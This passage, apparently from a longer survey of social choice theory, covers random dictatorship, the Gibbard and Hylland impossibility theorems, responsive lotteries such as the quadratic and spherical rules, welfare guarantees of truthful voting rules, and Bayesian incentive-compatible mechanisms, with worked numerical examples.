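Suppose each person values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and everybody else's favourite at 0. If everyone is equally likely to be the dictator, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting their favourite, so their expected utility is 0.001. The second choice would give everyone 0.9, which is 900 times as much.

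Nobody gains by naming the alternative worth 0.9 to them as their favourite. Someone who did so would move a thousandth of the probability to it from an alternative worth 1 to them, and lose 0.0001. Each of the other 999 people would gain 0.0009. They would all be far better off if everyone named it, but each person would do slightly better still by naming their own favourite.

The same problem arises in a group of two. Suppose Ann and Bob each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.6. A coin toss between their favourites gives each of them an expected value of 0.5, so both would prefer the compromise. Random dictatorship satisfies the ex post Pareto condition, which means there is never another alternative that everyone prefers to the winner. But before the draw, there may be a different lottery, or a single alternative for certain, that everyone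 prefers to random dictatorship. The ex ante Pareto condition requires that there be none. Gibbard proved for rankings, and Hylland for cardinal reports, that a strategy-proof rule that meets this condition must make one person an outright dictator.

### Which assumptions the theorem needs

Majority voting is a counterexample to the theorem when there are only two alternatives. With three or more, the theorem depends heavily on unanimity. Without that condition, a strategy-proof rule can respond to how strongly a person prefers one alternative to another, but it will sometimes fail to choose an alternative that everyone ranks first.

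In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) relax strategy-proofness for rules based on rankings. They count a lie as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. This allows more attractive rules than Gibbard's theorem does. However, a voter may still gain by lying under such a rule if the gaps between their utilities are the right size. The rule also cannot give extra weight to strong preferences, because it uses only rankings.

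The theorem also has to allow for people who are almost indifferent between their two best alternatives. Dutta and colleagues show that if unequal utilities had to differ by some minimum amount, a compromise could keep a small chance of winning. The assumption that people maximise expected utility matters for the impossibility, because the proof compares how different people value the same lotteries. It matters much less for the honesty of random dictatorship, because naming a favourite is the best report for anyone who prefers to move probability from a worse alternative to a better one.

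Letting a lottery select a shortlist instead of a single alternative does not appear to help. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) considers rules that assign probabilities to sets of alternatives and proves that, for the preferences over sets that it studies, random dictatorships are again the only strategy-proof and unanimous rules.

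### When people have more than one favourite

When a dictator has several equally good favourites, the dictator's ballot does not determine which of them wins. Gibbard describes a serial dictatorship, in which a fixed dictator narrows the choice to their favourites and a "prime henchman" picks from those. This is strategy-proof, but it is not a mixture of one-person and two-alternative rules, because the henchman's ballot sometimes matters. Gibbard argues that allowing ties still does not solve the problem, because whenever nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives, a strategy-proof rule has to behave like one of the mixtures he considers grossly defective.

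Hylland and Nandeibam both extended the theorem for cardinal reports to cover people with tied favourites. Strategy-proofness and unanimity then imply a weak random dictatorship. Each person still has a fixed weight, but the rule may divide it in any way among their favourites, and the division can depend on what other people report.

Not every weak random dictatorship is strategy-proof. Suppose Ann is indifferent between her favourites A and B, and the rule gives her whole weight to whichever of them Bob rates lower. If Bob likes C best and prefers A to B, he gains by claiming to prefer B. Giving Ann's weight to whichever of the two Bob rates higher would remove his reason to lie.

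Random serial dictatorship, a common method for handling ties, draws a random order of the people, and each in turn narrows the remaining alternatives to those they like best. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, note that it is strategy-proof and satisfies the ex post Pareto condition. They also give an example in which a different lottery would make some people better off and no one worse off.

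| Person | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and C tied, then B, then D |
| 2 | B and D tied, then A, then C |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |

If person 1 comes first in the order, A and C remain. Persons 2 and 3 would choose A from these, but person 4 would choose C. Across all the orders, A and B each have a probability of 5/12, and C and D each have a probability of 1/12. A coin toss between A and B would be better for all four people, whatever the sizes of their gaps. Person 3, for example, would exchange a 1/12 chance of D for the same chance of A, and a 1/12 chance of C for the same chance of B.

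Brandl and colleagues prove that no fair way of handling ties avoids the problem. They consider rules that use rankings with ties, treat all people alike and all alternatives alike, and agree with equal-chance random dictatorship when nobody is indifferent. With at least four people and four alternatives, every such rule either wastes probability in this way or gives someone a reason to lie. This holds even under the weaker notion of truthfulness that Brandt and Lederer use.

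### What random dictatorship has in its favour

Random dictatorship is easy to explain and requires people to report only their favourite. It also divides power equally if everyone has the same chance of being the dictator, unlike an ordinary dictatorship. Random serial dictatorship is often used to assign objects to people, and Brandl and colleagues link its popularity there to its equal treatment of participants.

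It also gives minorities a chance in proportion to their size, as it did for the forty B supporters in the earlier example. A group might accept an occasional unlucky draw over a long series of small decisions, but it would probably be less willing to let a single ballot settle an important one, especially when most people strongly oppose the option on that ballot.

If Mr Smith and his three companions drew one of their names each evening and let that person choose, he could expect a quiet chat on about one evening in four. A majority vote for bridge would never give him one. But his chance would be the same whether he was tired and badly wanted the chat or hardly minded what they did.

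## Truthful lotteries that respond to intensity, and what they cost

Hylland's theorem assumes unanimity. A group that gives up this requirement can get truthful reports of within-person intensity and act on them, but it still cannot do this for between-person intensity. The extra randomness also makes outcomes worse, and computer scientists have tried to measure by how much.

### Choosing from a curved set of lotteries

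Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, consider one person who reports a utility for each alternative, such as a window, middle or aisle seat on a flight. A rule turns the report into a lottery over the alternatives, and the person gets whichever one is drawn. Feige and Tennenholtz require the true utilities to be the only best report, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the scale, which is a stronger condition than strategy-proofness. Giving people their reported favourite fails this test, because someone who likes the window seat best gets it whether they report 0.9 or 0.1 for the aisle.

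With three alternatives, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. A person's utilities determine the direction in which expected utility rises fastest, and the person wants the available point farthest in that direction. If the rule offers only a few lotteries, the same one is best for a range of directions, so people with different utilities get the same lottery. If it offers all the points on a circle, every direction has its own best point. The rule finds this point from the reported utilities, so a false report gets the person a worse lottery. An ellipse or an egg shape also works, but a shape with corners or flat sides does not.

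The spherical rule uses the largest circle that fits in the triangle, centred on the lottery that gives each alternative an equal chance. With more alternatives, the circle becomes a sphere. For *m* alternatives, the probability of alternative i is

*p*(i) = 1/*m* + [*u*(i) − *ū*] / [*D* × √(*m*(*m* − 1))],

where *ū* is the average of the person's utilities and *D* is the square root of the sum of their squared differences from that average. Someone with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 gets the three alternatives with probabilities of 60.1%, 37.2% and 2.7%.

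No alternative can have a probability above 2/*m*, because a larger sphere would include negative probabilities. A person who cares about only one of ten alternatives therefore gets it just 20% of the time, and each of the others about 9% of the time.

The third theorem of Ehlers and colleagues does not apply to this rule because the rule is not uniformly continuous near indifference, where tiny changes in the raw utilities can change the lottery substantially. Feige and Tennenholtz presumed that their geometric method yields every continuous rule of this kind but did not write out a proof. Frongillo and Kash later showed how to characterise responsive lotteries with a general theorem that also covers auctions and payments for honest forecasts (*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, 2012).

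### The quadratic lottery for three alternatives

Feige and Tennenholtz also give a rule for three alternatives that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a person's best alternative is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the person reports *x* for the one in the middle. The quadratic lottery uses these probabilities:

- best alternative: (4 − *x*²)/6
- middle alternative: (1 + 2*x*)/6
- worst alternative: (1 − *x*)²/6

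The table shows what happens to someone whose true utility for the middle alternative is 0.6.

| Reported *x* | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 0.812 |
| 0.6 | 60.7% | 36.7% | 2.7% | 0.827 |
| 0.8 | 56.0% | 43.3% | 0.7% | 0.820 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.800 |

If the true utility is *u*, the expected utility of reporting *x* is

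[4 + *u* + *u*² − (*x* − *u*)²]/6.

The report affects only the last term, so a lie lowers expected utility by one sixth of the square of its size. Lying about the order of the alternatives does not help either, because the reported best always has the largest probability and the reported worst the smallest.

Another way to run the same lottery shows why it works. The person gets their best alternative half of the time and the middle one a sixth of the time. In the remaining third of cases, a computer draws a number *t* at random between 0 and 1. If *t* is below *x*, the person gets the middle alternative. Otherwise, they get the best with probability *t* and the worst with probability 1 − *t*.

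This is how von Neumann and Morgenstern would measure a traveller's utility for Bangkok, by comparing it with gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam. A traveller whose utility for Bangkok is 0.75 prefers Bangkok when *t* is below 0.75 and the gamble when *t* is higher. Reporting 0.75 always gets the traveller the preferred option, while reporting 0.9 would mean going to Bangkok when *t* is 0.8, even though the traveller prefers the gamble.

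Asking the traveller to make a series of such choices would be less reliable. Feige and Tennenholtz point out that people may have no reason to answer honestly if they never receive what they choose. If the traveller receives everything he chooses, he may value a second trip differently after the first. A single responsive lottery avoids both problems.

The honest report of 0.6 still leaves a 2.7% chance of the worst alternative. Anyone who gets it may wish they had reported 1, which would have ruled it out. But a rule that never chose the worst alternative could not elicit *x*, because it would divide all the probability between the other two, and everyone would submit whichever report gave their favourite the largest share. In the quadratic lottery, a lower *x* makes both the favourite and the worst alternative more likely, so people have a reason not to understate how much they like the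 middle one.

A designer can make the worst alternative as unlikely as desired by running the quadratic lottery only occasionally and otherwise giving the person their favourite. If the lottery runs 1% of the time, someone who reports 0.6 gets the worst alternative about once in 3,750 draws. Reporting honestly is still the only optimal choice, but reporting 0 instead of 0.6 now lowers their expected utility by only 0.0006. Feige and Tennenholtz do not recommend going that far, because people would have so little reason to report carefully.

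They also give a cubic lottery, with probabilities of (6 − 2*x*³)/8, (1 + 3*x*²)/8 and (1 − 3*x*² + 2*x*³)/8. At *x* = 0.6, its expected utility is 0.852, compared with 0.827 for the quadratic lottery. However, someone who reports 0 instead of 0.6 loses 0.027, less than half as much as under the quadratic lottery.

With four alternatives, the person reports *x* and *y* for the two in the middle, and the quadratic lottery becomes:

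- best alternative: (6 − *x*² − *y*²)/12
- middle alternatives: (2 + 2*x*)/12 and (2 + 2*y*)/12
- worst alternative: [(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)²]/12

The best alternative now has at most a 50% chance, and an error of a given size in one report does half as much harm as before. The probabilities can also jump, which they do not do under the spherical rule. If *y* is 0.5 and *x* is barely above 0, the two lowest alternatives are almost equally good, but one has a 16.7% chance and the other 10.4%. A person who cannot decide which is worse may agonise over a choice that hardly matters to them.

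Feige and Tennenholtz think four is a good number of alternatives in practice. They suggest letting people move a slider for each alternative while a pie chart shows how the probabilities change. This might help people understand the lottery, but the rule is truthful only for those who judge lotteries by expected utility. Heo and Manjunath note that economists often defend ranking-based rules by arguing that people may not have expected-utility preferences, or may struggle to state them.

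### Using responsive lotteries in a group

The simplest way to adapt a responsive lottery for a group is to draw one person at random and use that person's report to set the lottery for everyone. A report matters only if the person who made it is drawn, so everyone still does best to report honestly.

Suppose Ann and Bob have different favourites, each values the other's favourite at 0, and both place the same value on a compromise. The table compares the quadratic lottery with random dictatorship, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

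| Value of the compromise to each | Chance that the compromise wins | Each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 0.420 |
| 0.6 | 36.7% | 0.537 |
| 0.9 | 46.7% | 0.687 |

When the compromise is worth more than 0.5, both prefer the quadratic lottery to random dictatorship, and the compromise becomes more likely to win as they like it more. But the lottery still puts a lot of probability on worse outcomes. A compromise worth 0.9 would give both of them 0.9 if it were certain to win, but it isn't, and one worth 0.1 still wins a fifth of the time.

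The loss is clearer when Ann and Bob agree. If both have utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, they would choose A without a draw. The quadratic lottery chooses A only 60.7% of the time and occasionally chooses C, which both like least.

They could reduce this loss by using random dictatorship 99% of the time and the quadratic lottery otherwise. A would then win 99.6% of the time. But when Ann and Bob disagreed, a compromise worth 0.6 to both would win less than 0.4% of the time. Such a mixture can come as close to unanimity as the group likes, but strength of preference then has almost no effect.

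### What people pay for influence

In the Clarke rule, people pay money when their reports change the outcome. Feige and Tennenholtz show how to imitate this without money. Their mechanism adds the person's normalised utilities to random bids from an imaginary opponent, and the group chooses the alternative with the highest total. In place of a payment, the mechanism moves some probability from the person's best alternative to their worst.

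Giving up probability cannot reveal who cares more, because losing probability, unlike losing money, is worse for people who have more at stake. Mr Smith could use a responsive lottery to show that he much prefers a quiet chat to his second choice, but not that the choice matters more to him than to his companions.

Feige and Tennenholtz give an example of how responsive lotteries could inform a larger decision. A company wants to give its employees 100-dollar gift certificates, and it gets a big discount if almost all of them are for the same chain of shops. It offers each employee in a small sample a responsive lottery whose possible prizes are a certificate for one chain, a certificate for another, 50 dollars in cash and 100 dollars in cash. The sampled employees get whatever they win, and the company uses their reports to choose one chain for everybody else.

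The sampled employees have no reason to lie, provided they do not care what their colleagues receive. The company can also use the cash prizes to compare how much money the certificates are worth to different employees, though a dollar may mean more to some people than to others. The method works only if the sampled employees can receive separate prizes, so a town could not use it to decide where to build a road that all its residents share.

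### Earlier truthful rules that use utilities

Responsive lotteries belong to a wider family of truthful rules that use utilities. Gibbard's 1978 theorem allowed a person to choose from a finite list of lotteries, but choices from such a list cannot distinguish every possible set of utilities. According to Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, Xavier Freixas showed in 1984 that a cardinal rule can sometimes leave some people better off, and nobody worse off, than any ordinal rule would. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers* (Barberà, Bogomolnaia and van der Stel, 1998) describes a large class of such rules.

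*A method for eliciting utilities and its application to collective choice* (2006) describes another approach, in which the designer infers a person's utilities from what they do in a decision problem, so the report itself need not be honest. Applied to a group, the method selects the alternative with the highest total utility, but only under simplifying assumptions about people's utilities and how they choose their voting strategies.

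### How much total utility a truthful rule can guarantee

Economists had found many truthful rules that use utilities, but had no agreed way to say which was best. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proposed comparing them by the total normalised utility they achieve. For a given set of preferences, a rule's share is its expected total divided by the total for the best alternative. The rule's guarantee is its lowest share across all possible sets of preferences. Range voting would have a guarantee of 1 if everyone voted honestly, but voters have reason to exaggerate.

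Three voters with the following utilities show what is lost by using only rankings.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 3 | almost 1 | 0 | 1 |

A has a total of almost 2, and B and C each have a total of about 1. But each alternative comes first in one ranking, second in another and last in the third. An ordinal rule that treats all voters and all alternatives alike must therefore give each alternative a one-third chance, so the expected total is about 1.33, or two thirds of A's total.

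The quadratic lottery, applied to a randomly drawn voter, does better. Voter 3 likes A almost as much as C, so A has a 50% chance if voter 3 is drawn. The chance is 66.7% if voter 1 is drawn and 16.7% if voter 2 is drawn. Averaged over the three voters, A wins 44.4% of the time, and the expected total is about 1.44, or 72% of the best total.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen compare the guarantees of several rules for three alternatives and a large number of voters.

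| Rule | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| An alternative drawn at random | 1/3 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/2 |
| Majority vote between two alternatives drawn at random | 1/2 |
| Best ordinal rule that consults one random voter | between 0.610 and 0.611 |
| Best ordinal rule of any kind | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Quadratic lottery for a random voter | 0.618 |
| Quadratic lottery 71% of the time, otherwise random dictatorship | more than 0.660 |

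The last rule uses utilities and guarantees more than any truthful ordinal rule can. It gives the drawn voter's second choice a chance of between 12% and 35.5%, depending on how much the voter likes it. The ordinal rule that guarantees 0.610 always gives the second choice a chance of about 26%. The improvement is modest. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no rule based on a single random voter can guarantee more than 0.75.

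They also show that no truthful rule of any kind can guarantee 0.94 when there are at least three voters and three alternatives. The proof uses these utilities:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 2.3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. To reach 94% of the best total, a rule must choose A at least 54% of the time. Voter 1 then gets at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838.

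Now suppose voter 1 claims that A is worth almost nothing. The reported totals are about 1.6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and the rule must achieve at least 1.88. Every lottery that does this is worth at least 0.88 to voter 1 at their true utilities. Voter 1 therefore gains by lying, so a rule that guarantees 94% cannot be truthful.

The best truthful rule for three alternatives may score anywhere between 0.660 and 0.94. The 0.94 figure is only an upper limit, and a rule close to it may not exist.

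### Why the guarantee falls with more alternatives

These guarantees become very small when there are many alternatives. Drawing one of the *m* alternatives at random guarantees 1/*m*, because each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and is drawn with probability 1/*m*. Random dictatorship guarantees about the same, and a majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives guarantees only on the order of 1/*m*².

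Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a simple ordinal rule that does better when there are enough alternatives. Three quarters of the time, it picks an alternative at random. Otherwise, it picks a voter at random and chooses at random among that voter's top √*m* (rounded down) alternatives. They prove that it guarantees at least 0.37*m*^(−3/4) of the best total.

The proof considers three possibilities:

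- If even the best alternative has a low total, a random alternative does well enough by comparison.
- If people like many alternatives, a random one has a high expected total.
- If the best alternative has a high total but most people like only a few alternatives, many people must have it near the top of their rankings. Choosing from a random voter's top √*m* alternatives then finds it often enough.

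The guarantee is still low. With 10,000 alternatives, it is 0.037% of the best total, compared with 0.01% for a random choice. The formula exceeds 1/*m* only when there are at least 54 alternatives, although the rule may do better than this bound.

No truthful ordinal rule can do much better, and neither can a rule that uses only one random voter's report, even if that report gives the voter's exact utilities. Both kinds of rule can guarantee at most some constant times *m*^(−2/3).

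An example with 1,001 alternatives and 1,100 voters shows why. Each of 1,000 voters likes a different alternative and values all the others at almost 0, ranking Z last. Each of the other 100 voters values a separate set of ten alternatives at almost 1 and Z slightly less. Z's total value is therefore about 100, and no other alternative's total is much more than 2.

Suppose the rule draws one voter and treats all alternatives alike. With probability 1/11, that voter is one of the 100 who like Z. Such a voter ranks ten alternatives above Z, so Z then has at most a 1/11 chance of winning. If Z had a better chance than one of those ten, the voter could gain by swapping the two on their ballot. Voters who rank Z last add very little to its chances, so Z wins less than 1% of the time. When Z loses, the winner has only about 2% of Z's total. The rule therefore achieves at most about 3% of the best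 total. A rule that uses the ballots only to decide between two randomly drawn alternatives does no better, because it rarely draws Z.

Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, found a rule that reaches this order. Half of the time it is a random dictatorship, and otherwise it chooses at random from a random voter's top *m*^(1/3) alternatives. The upper limit applies only to ordinal rules and rules that consult one voter, although Lee presents the result as the best possible for all truthful rules. A truthful rule that combines several voters' utilities might do better.

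Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a stronger limit for cases where people can be indifferent between alternatives and the number of alternatives, *m*, is vastly larger than the number of people. No truthful rule can then guarantee more than order (log log *m*)/(log *m*), which falls towards zero as *m* grows, though much more slowly than *m*^(−2/3).

### How the normalisation affects the result

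These guarantees depend on scaling each person's utilities so that the gap between their best and worst alternatives is 1. Another common method sets the worst alternative at 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. The two methods can produce different best alternatives.

Suppose five people value A at 1 and B and C at 0. Six others value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. On this scale, the totals are 5 for A, 6 for B and 5.4 for C, so B is best. If we rescale each person's utilities to add up to 1, the six value B at about 0.53 and C at about 0.47. The totals become 5 for A, 3.2 for B and 2.8 for C, so A is best. Rescaling doesn't change anyone's preferences over lotteries, and neither scale shows which people care more about the decision.

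Without any normalisation, truthful rules can guarantee almost nothing. Lee considers *m* people who each have a different favourite among *m* alternatives. Only one of them has much at stake, and that person values their favourite far above everything else. A truthful ordinal rule produces the same lottery whoever that person is. At least one alternative has at most a 1/*m* chance, and if that is this person's favourite, the rule achieves only about 1/*m* of the best total.

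The quadratic lottery is truthful but not ordinal, so Lee is wrong to assume that every truthful rule is ordinal. Lee's conclusion still holds for cardinal rules because, except at ties, multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number does not change a truthful lottery. When total utility includes differences in how much people care, no truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/*m*, which a group could guarantee by ignoring all the reports and drawing an alternative at random.

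### What later work added

In *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018) considered *m* alternatives and people whose utilities each add up to 1. They found that no truthful rule can guarantee more than order 1/√*m* of the highest possible total utility. If the rule must also satisfy unanimity, the limit falls to order 1/*m*, which can be much lower when there are many alternatives.

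Reporting utilities instead of rankings helps little in their setting. Truthful ordinal rules can guarantee a share of order 1/√(*m* log *m*), which is close to the limit. Bhaskar and Ghosh designed a class of cardinal rules, called randomised hyperspherical mechanisms, with a guarantee of the same order. For large *m*, using utilities can improve the order of the guarantee by at most a factor of √(log *m*).

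The benefit is limited because the lottery must be truthful, as a different type of ballot shows. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* considers voters who each get their own random threshold and approve the alternatives worth at least that much to them. If thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a voter who values an alternative at 0.6 approves it 60% of the time, so in a large electorate the share of voters who approve an alternative is close to its average utility. This method is nearly optimal if voters are honest, but they may be able to manipulate it. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) concludes from research on such elections that the best truthful lotteries are essentially ordinal. These lotteries do almost as well as the best ordinal rules that don't have to be truthful.

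Gibbard's mixture theorem describes every truthful ordinal rule. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen called finding a similar description for cardinal rules an open problem, and it apparently remains one. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, cites theorems on cardinal rules by Hylland, Dutta and colleagues, Nandeibam, and Ehlers and colleagues. These results cover rules that satisfy unanimity or some form of continuity, but they do not describe all other truthful cardinal rules.

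One difficulty is that under a truthful cardinal rule, moving an alternative up a voter's ranking can reduce its chance of winning, which can never happen under a truthful ordinal rule. Bhaskar and Ghosh found that this can happen under their hyperspherical rules, and it can also happen under the spherical rule of Feige and Tennenholtz. For example, if a person reports 1 for B, 0.9 for A, 0.1 for C and 0 for D, A has a 37.8% chance. If the person instead reports 1 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.8 for C and 0 for D, A moves from second place to first, but its chance falls to 36.8% because C now has a much higher utility. Gibbard's proof for rankings relies on swapping neighbouring alternatives one pair at a time, and that method does not work for rules like these.

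## Weaker truthfulness and narrower ranges of preference

Strategy-proofness requires an honest report to be each person's best choice whatever everyone else reports, and the impossibility theorems also assume that people may have almost any preferences. A group may not need conditions this strong, because its members rarely know each other's reports in advance and some patterns of preference may never occur.

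### Honesty that pays on average

A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if each person does best on average by reporting honestly, given their beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming that the others are honest. For each report *r* a person could make, let *P*(*r*) be the average of the lotteries it would lead to, weighted by how likely the person thinks each combination of the others' reports is. The condition is that

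expected utility of *P*(true report) ≥ expected utility of *P*(any other report).

Every strategy-proof rule satisfies this condition, but so do some other rules. With those, a person may see everyone else's reports and regret having been honest, even though honesty had a better expected outcome beforehand.

The weaker condition doesn't help a group find out who cares more, because the scale argument also applies to average lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues prove that multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number leaves their average chance of each alternative unchanged, if these chances vary continuously with the report. Under uniform continuity, the average chances depend only on the person's ranking. They state both results for any beliefs, including those that depend on a person's own preferences. But their definition evaluates a lie using the beliefs of someone who really has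 the reported preferences, not the beliefs of the person lying, so the argument is secure only if people's beliefs about others do not depend on their own preferences.

A person's average chance of getting their preferred option can stay the same however strongly they prefer it, even when the outcome in a particular case depends on reported intensity. In an example by Schmitz and Tröger, two people choose between A and B, and each values B over A by −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If they agree, they get the option they both prefer. If they disagree equally strongly, a coin toss decides, and if they disagree with unequal strength, A wins. Someone who prefers B by 2 gets it 62.5% of the time, and so does someone who prefers it by 1, so neither gains by misreporting the strength of their preference. Both people have the same expected utility as under a majority vote with a coin toss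 for ties.

People still gain by exaggerating when a rule chooses the alternative with the largest weighted sum of reported utilities. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if each person thinks the others' utilities could take any values up to a fixed maximum, no such rule is truthful on average unless one person has all the weight.

They sketch another proof, based on the Clarke rule. Choosing the alternative with the highest total reported utility is truthful when people make the Clarke payments. A standard theorem shows that how a truthful rule chooses alternatives determines how a person's average payment varies with their report. Since the average Clarke payment does vary, the same choices cannot be truthful without payments.

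### A private value for the compromise

*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) instead examines within-person intensity, with an example of two people choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian above English above Chinese, the other has the opposite ranking, and both know this. Each values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. Only the value that each places on the English restaurant, the compromise, is private. These two values are independent, and both people know how likely each possible value is.

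Let *s* and *t* be the two values. Either person's favourite gives a total utility of 1, so the ideal rule chooses the compromise when *s* + *t* is more than 1. When *s* + *t* is less than 1, it chooses one of the favourites. Both give the same total, so the rule can use the choice between them to reward honesty. In effect, people accept a lower chance of their favourite in exchange for a better chance of the compromise.

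The available probability is not quite enough for this. Suppose that whenever *s* + *t* is below 1, the first person gets their favourite with probability 1 − *t* and the second gets theirs with probability 1 − *s*. The first person then chooses between the compromise, worth *s*, and a chance worth 1 − *t*. Reporting honestly always gets them the larger of these, and the same is true for the second person. But if *s* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.4, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3.

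Börgers and Postl prove that any truthful version of the ideal rule would need the same average probabilities as this one. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each favourite must be chosen with an average probability of 1/3 and the compromise with 1/2. These add up to 7/6, which is more than 1, so no such rule exists.

The best truthful rule still comes very close to the ideal rule. Börgers and Postl computed it for 80 evenly spaced values per person. It chooses the compromise in almost the same cases as the ideal rule, except when one person values the compromise at less than about 0.08. It loses about 0.015% of total utility, whereas a coin toss between the two favourites would lose about 14%. They repeated the calculation for 100 distributions of values, and the loss was always below 0.025%.

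If the rule gives one person's utility more weight than the other's, the loss can reach about 5%. The ideal rule would then never choose the favourite of the person with less weight, so that person would have nothing to give up in exchange for the compromise. The best truthful rule has to choose that favourite occasionally so that people report their preferences truthfully.

Reported intensity strongly affects the outcome here, but both rankings must be public, and the designer has to fit the lotteries to the known distribution of values. A person who found out the other's value could sometimes gain by lying. Each report also measures only how the compromise compares with that person's own best and worst alternatives.

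Asking about intensity can still help when rankings are private. The economist Semin Kim shows that a rule that uses utilities and is truthful on average can achieve higher total utility than any rule based on rankings. With exactly three alternatives, Kim's rule is closely related to a ballot on which voters give 1 to their favourite, 0 to their last choice and one of two fixed scores to the alternative in between. This ballot coarsely records within-person intensity.

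### Weights set in advance

With two alternatives and independent preferences, a truthful rule must give people the same average chance of getting their way however strongly they say they feel. Schmitz and Tröger apply this to a group whose members are alike before they learn their preferences, each equally likely to prefer either alternative. A member's expected utility then depends only on how often they get their way. Majority rule satisfies as many people as possible in every decision, so no truthful rule that treats members alike can give them a higher expected utility.

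Some members may usually have more at stake than others. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, prove that the truthful rule with the highest expected total utility is a weighted majority vote, where each person's weight is their expected gain from getting their way.

Suppose five neighbours vote on changes to a shared swimming pool, and each vote is weighted by how much the group expects that person to gain, on average, from getting their way. Ann lives beside the pool and has a weight of 5, while the other four have 2 each. With one ally, Ann outvotes the other three by 7 to 6, even on a proposal that she barely cares about and they dread, because the weights are set in advance and don't depend on what people report.

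The weight of a person's vote can also depend on which side they take. If people gain 1 on average from a reform they like and lose 3 from one they dislike, a reform raises expected total utility only if more than 75% of them support it, so the best rule requires that supermajority.

Votes can reveal more about strength of preference when people's preferences are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger describe three people who usually all mildly prefer the same alternative, though occasionally one of them strongly prefers the other. A rule that lets a lone dissenter win gives everyone a higher expected utility than any strategy-proof rule that treats people alike, and it is truthful on average. Someone who mildly prefers A expects the other two to prefer A as well, so voting for B would probably make B win. But if they knew that someone else had voted for B, they could make A win by voting for B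 too, since the remaining A voter would then be the lone dissenter. The rule only counts votes, but it favours strong preferences because the designer knows that a lone dissenter probably cares more.

### When the rule must treat everyone alike

A homeowners' association may have to give all its members equal votes even if everyone knows that some usually care more. Azrieli and colleagues show that reported intensity can help here. In their example, three members must decide whether to adopt a reform. Ann and Bob will each gain 10 or lose 100 from it, and Cy will gain or lose 1. For each member, a gain and a loss are equally likely.

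If the rule can use only the number of supporters, it should require unanimity, because any single opponent may well be someone who would lose 100. Unanimity gives an expected total utility of 2.625. Adopting the reform whenever Ann and Bob both want it would raise this to 5, but a rule that treats members alike cannot disregard only Cy's vote.

Azrieli and colleagues instead let each member report a gain of 10 or 1 or a loss of 1 or 100. The rule adopts the reform in these cases:

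- All three members report gains.
- Two members report a gain of 10 and one reports a loss of 1.
- Two members report a gain of 1 and one reports a loss of 100.
- All three members report a loss of 100.

When everyone is honest, this rule adopts the reform exactly when Ann and Bob both want it, so the expected total is 5. The last two cases never arise from honest reports, but they remove the incentive to lie. Without the last case, Cy could block a reform he disliked by claiming that he would lose 100. With all four cases, the reform has a 25% chance of being adopted whatever Cy reports. Ann and Bob each get a 50% chance of the reform by reporting either gain and no chance by reporting either loss.

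The reports thus identify the members with high stakes, and the rule gives those members more influence. But this works only because the designer already knows that two members have high stakes and how large those stakes are. Azrieli and colleagues extend the example to groups in which every member has at least a small chance of each of the four values. They acknowledge that such rules depend delicately on everyone knowing the correct probabilities. They also prove that in a group of two, reported intensity cannot improve on the best rule that only counts supporters.

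### Beliefs in a large electorate

An election designer is unlikely to know so precisely what voters believe about each other. *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences* (McLennan, 2007) looks for rules that work for a wide range of beliefs. It assumes that each voter regards the other voters' rankings as independent draws from a single distribution. A rule is weakly strategy-proof if no such voter can gain by lying, whatever the distribution and whatever utilities fit the voter's ranking.

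This is less demanding than full strategy-proofness, because a lie may succeed only if the others vote in a pattern that the voter has no reason to expect. In a group of three, for example, if the first voter thinks the second may have one ranking and the third another, she must think the reverse equally likely.

Yet McLennan proves that the relaxation gains almost nothing. With at least three alternatives, random dictatorship with equal chances is the only weakly strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and never chooses an alternative if all voters prefer the same other one. The result also holds in a model where voters do not know how many people will vote.

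Suppose a voter whose true ranking is A reports B instead, and this lie changes the result for some combinations of the other votes. We can choose a belief for the voter that makes one of those combinations far more likely than all the others, so the voter can plan as if they knew it would occur. If reporting B does not help the voter in that case, then a voter whose true ranking is B gains by reporting A.

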